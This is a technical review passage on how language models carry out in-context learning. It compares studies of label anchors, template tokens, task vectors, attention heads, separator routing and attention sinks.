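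### Labels as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that information from the preceding text collects at a label such as "Sports" in the model's early layers, then moves from the label to the last token of the prompt in later layers. They studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four classification datasets, using prompts with one demonstration per category and no instruction.

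To test the first step, they stopped the labels from attending to any earlier token in five layers at a time. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' output considerably. Blocking it in the last five, or isolating randomly chosen words instead of labels, had almost no effect. For the second step, they checked whether the attention from the last token to each label predicted the model's answer. In the later layers it did so fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

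The blocking result is ambiguous in the same way as much of the evidence on templates. In one printed example, a news item from the "World" category, the model's most probable next words were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After the block, they included a line break, "The" and "Google", but no category name. The model still chose "World" when restricted to the labels. In this case, the block stopped the model from predicting a label without changing which label it ranked highest.

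In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the stored vectors of a few tokens and discarded the rest of the demonstrations. When they kept only the labels' vectors, the model gave common words like "the" a higher probability than any label, so they also kept the vectors of template tokens such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

| What the model could use | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.9 | 56.8 |
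| Vectors of formatting and labels | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Formatting and labels as plain text | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| Vectors of formatting and random other words | 40.0 | 31.5 |

(Average accuracy over the four datasets, in percent.)

The second and third rows use the same words, but only the second row's vectors come from a model that had processed the full demonstrations. The gap of almost 15 points between them in GPT-J is therefore good evidence that formatting and label tokens hold information from the inputs. It parallels the gap between masking and deletion in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The last row suggests that the labels hold much of this information, since the formatting vectors do poorly without them. However, when Wang and colleagues drew 20 sets of random words and kept the one that best preserved the model's answers, GPT-J reached 52.3 percent, so some other words can work nearly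 as well as the labels.

Bai and colleagues present their result as extending this account from labels to template tokens. Their evidence comes from runs in which the labels were masked but the template was readable. All four core models still did better on AGNews and TREC than with no demonstrations, but three of them gained less than 1 point on DBPedia. The instruction also helped the template by naming the categories, which Wang and colleagues' prompts did not do.

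Some of these scores are hard to explain if template tokens mainly supply information. With the labels masked, Llama 33B scores 17.3 percent on SST2 when the whole template is unmasked, and 88.9 percent when the colons are masked too. OpenLlama 3B's score rises from 14.3 to 73.2 percent in the same comparison. Perhaps an unmasked "Sentiment:" followed by a masked label leads the model to produce something other than a label.

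### The same tokens with a fixed choice of labels

If the template helps partly by getting the model to produce a label at all, it should help less when the model has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored answers this way in *Implicit In-Context Learning*. They ran Wang and colleagues' compression, which keeps only formatting and label tokens, on Llama 2 7B as a baseline for their own method. Bai and colleagues tested the same model with only the template and labels of the demonstrations readable, and their study shares four datasets with Li, Xu and colleagues' study.

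| Dataset | Bai: no demonstrations | Bai: template and labels | Bai: full prompt | Li: no demonstrations | Li: template and labels | Li: full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 50.2 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 85.7 |
| SST2 | 50.4 | 82.6 | 93.2 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 94.4 |
| TREC | 57.2 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| DBPedia | 6.4 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 81.4 | 96.6 |

On SST2, the two studies report nearly the same scores with the full prompt and with only the template and labels, but different scores without demonstrations. Bai and colleagues find that the template and labels add 32 points, while Li and colleagues find almost no gain. Averaged over the four datasets, the gain is 30 points in the first study and 13 in the second. The most likely reason for the difference is a fixed choice of labels, which raises the score without demonstrations.

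The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues used no instruction and gave five demonstrations per category (one for DBPedia), while Bai and colleagues gave four in total. The difference in demonstrations probably explains the TREC result, since TREC has six categories and four demonstrations can't cover them all. Even so, the results suggest that a large part of the template's measured benefit on some datasets comes from the format of the answer.

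Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the other tokens account for a larger share of the benefit. Across all nine of their datasets, average accuracy is 58.1 percent without demonstrations, 68.3 percent with formatting and labels, and 76.4 percent with full demonstrations, so formatting and labels recover a little over half of the benefit. They test a similar idea in one of the same models, but they don't repeat the comparison between template, stopword and content tokens.

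### Task vectors

A task vector is an internal vector, taken from a prompt with demonstrations, that makes the model do the task when given no demonstrations. Hendel et al. and Todd et al. discovered such vectors independently in 2023, and Todd et al. called them function vectors. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each prompt lists pairs such as "hot → cold" and "big → small". The experimenter takes the vectors at the arrows in one of the middle layers and averages them over many prompts. Adding this average to the model's vectors for a bare "fast →" makes the model answer "slow".

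The arrow is a template token, and so is the "Answer:" that ends Bai and colleagues' prompts. Research on task vectors therefore already shows that a template token at the end of the prompt can hold usable information about the task.

The same is very likely true of the earlier template tokens. A position cannot attend to later tokens, so the model computes the "Answer:" in the fourth demonstration as if the prompt had ended there, after three demonstrations. Any task vector that would exist at the end of that shorter prompt also exists inside the longer one. But the model need not reuse that vector at the test example's "Answer:" and could instead compute a new one there from the labels.

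Kharlapenko and colleagues examined what these vectors contain in Gemma 1 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into a small number of more interpretable components, called features. Some features improved one specific task when added to a prompt without demonstrations. About 90 percent of these features' total activation was on arrows, compared with 6.5 percent on outputs, 3.2 percent on inputs and 0.5 percent on line breaks.

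The high figure for arrows fits the claim that template tokens encode the task, but the low figure for line breaks doesn't fit Bai and colleagues' finding that line breaks are important. Both figures partly reflect the method, because the features came from vectors at the arrows. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found features that become active earlier in the prompt, where a task has just been completed. Disabling those features also disabled the ones at the arrows, so the information at the arrows depends on what the model computed at earlier positions.

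A single vector usually doesn't fully replace the demonstrations. In Li and colleagues' tests, task vectors averaged 66.2 percent, less than half of the way from the score with no demonstrations to the score with full demonstrations. On two of the nine datasets, both about sentiment, they did slightly worse than no demonstrations. Bai and colleagues cite further work from 2025 on these limits. Tikhonov and colleagues found that complex tasks often need several vectors, and Dong and colleagues found that the approach has trouble with "high-rank" tasks, where rank is a mathematical measure of complexity. Yang and colleagues showed that an additional training objective can strengthen the vectors. If one vector at the last token isn't enough, the model probably keeps drawing on other positions, which could include labels and template tokens.

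### Which attention heads do the work?

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and compute their own attention weights. Much of the research on in-context learning is about which heads matter, and there are two main candidates.

Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads are the main source of in-context learning. Their copying could explain why a repeated template helps. At the final "Answer:", an induction head would find the earlier copies of "Answer:" and raise the probability of the labels that followed them. Another possible explanation involves function-vector heads, whose outputs add up to a task vector.

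Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a prompt containing the same random 50-token sequence twice. They measured how strongly each head, at a token's second occurrence, attended to the token that had followed that token's first occurrence. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations to make the prompt uninformative, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

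Next, they disabled between 1 and 20 percent of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring, by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. They tested the models on 19 tasks with 10 demonstrations each. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size.

Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap a little, and heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while sparing the top 2 percent of the other kind. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little damage as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still did a lot. They trace the disagreement with the earlier work mainly to its measure of in-context learning, which was how much better a model predicts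 the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more on that measure in most of the models.

These results are compatible with Bai and colleagues' findings, because heads move information between the token positions that hold it. A function-vector head could read from a label, a template token or both. The results make it less likely that simple copying accounts for most of the benefit of demonstrations. But many of the 19 tasks come from a collection that includes naming a country's capital, where copying an earlier answer doesn't help. In classification, the right answer has often already appeared in the prompt, so induction heads may contribute more there. Llama 2 7B, the only Llama model in the study, had unusually low function-vector scores, so the results may transfer less well to the models that Bai and colleagues used.

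### Tracing the route between positions

Finding out where the heads read from requires cutting the connections between particular positions. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B on five simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or giving a country's capital. Their template has no words, only a tab between each input and its output and a line break between demonstrations.

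Unlike masking, their method for cutting the connection from position A to position B leaves A visible to B. They replaced the vectors B would receive from A with vectors from a different prompt, which had the same tabs and line breaks but random words in place of the inputs and outputs. A separator treated this way still marks the format but no longer holds any information about the task.

When they did this to every separator except the last, accuracy fell only a little in prompts with 10 demonstrations.

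| Task | 1 demonstration | 3 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 62 → 41 | 96 → 92 | 99 → 92 |
| Country to capital | 80 → 62 | 90 → 87 | 88 → 85 |
| Copying | 99 → 87 | 100 → 88 | 100 → 92 |
| Capitalization | 39 → 29 | 97 → 87 | 99 → 91 |
| Person to sport | 89 → 86 | 86 → 88 | 91 → 93 |

(Accuracy in percent, before and after cutting the separators' connections. Each test set has 100 cases, so differences of a few points may be chance.)

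In the 9B and 27B versions, the loss with 10 demonstrations never exceeded 5 points. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that separators may indicate to the model that a template is present but are not needed to gather information about the task. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that template tokens matter because of what they store. Bai and colleagues' masking removes both the format marker and the stored information, so it can't separate their effects.

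The information mostly took another route, passing first from earlier demonstrations to later ones, mostly in the lower layers, and then from the outputs to the last separator. With only the connections from each input to its own output, from all the outputs to the last separator, and from the new input, the model kept at least 85 percent of its full accuracy on three tasks, but it fell from 88 to 41 percent on capitals and from 99 to 55 percent on capitalization. Adding connections from earlier inputs to later inputs, and from earlier outputs to later outputs, restored at least 90 percent of full accuracy on every task. The function-vector heads mostly did the final reading from the outputs. This supports Wang and colleagues' account of labels, but adds an earlier step in which information passes between demonstrations.

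Separators became more useful when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which 7 of the 10 verbs, like "put", don't change in the past tense, so most of the demonstrations also fitted copying. The full model scored 95 percent. Cutting the separators lowered this to 85 percent, and leaving only the simplest route lowered it to 56 percent. Separators can therefore carry task information that the model uses, at least when individual demonstrations are ambiguous.

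It's unclear how far this applies to classification, because a tab, unlike "Answer:", has no meaning of its own, and a one-word input leaves little to summarize. According to Bakalova and colleagues, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that in text classification, information about each input passes through the template word "label" to the label itself, and the test example then copies labels from demonstrations with similar inputs. Removing the connections to and from the template word lowered accuracy. This mechanism is closer to the one Bai and colleagues propose, and the tasks are closer to theirs. But the connections were removed outright, so the loss could again come from hiding the format. Replacing the vectors at "Answer:" in Bai and colleagues' news prompts with vectors from a prompt of random words would help settle this.

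### Attention sinks

Masking can also lower accuracy when a token neither stores information nor marks the format. A position's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head must assign weight even when no token is useful. Models often put this weight on a token that contributes little to the result, known as an attention sink. The first token of a text is the usual example, but punctuation can also be a sink. Masking a sink forces the weight onto other tokens, which may disrupt the model's computation. Heavy attention to a line break is therefore not evidence of aggregation, and a loss of accuracy when the line break is masked is not evidence by itself.

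One of Bai and colleagues' supplementary experiments hints at such an effect. In their rerun with the longer stopword list, they also masked a special marker token that is not part of the text, and they attribute the differences from their main results to this masking. With only stopwords and labels unmasked, Llama 13B scored 27.4 percent on DBPedia in the rerun, compared with 50.7 percent in the main experiment, even though the longer list left more words unmasked. Llama 7B fell from 43.0 to 28.9 percent. Scores didn't fall for the other two models or on most other datasets. If the marker is the one that opens the prompt, it can't contain information about the demonstrations, because it comes before all of them.
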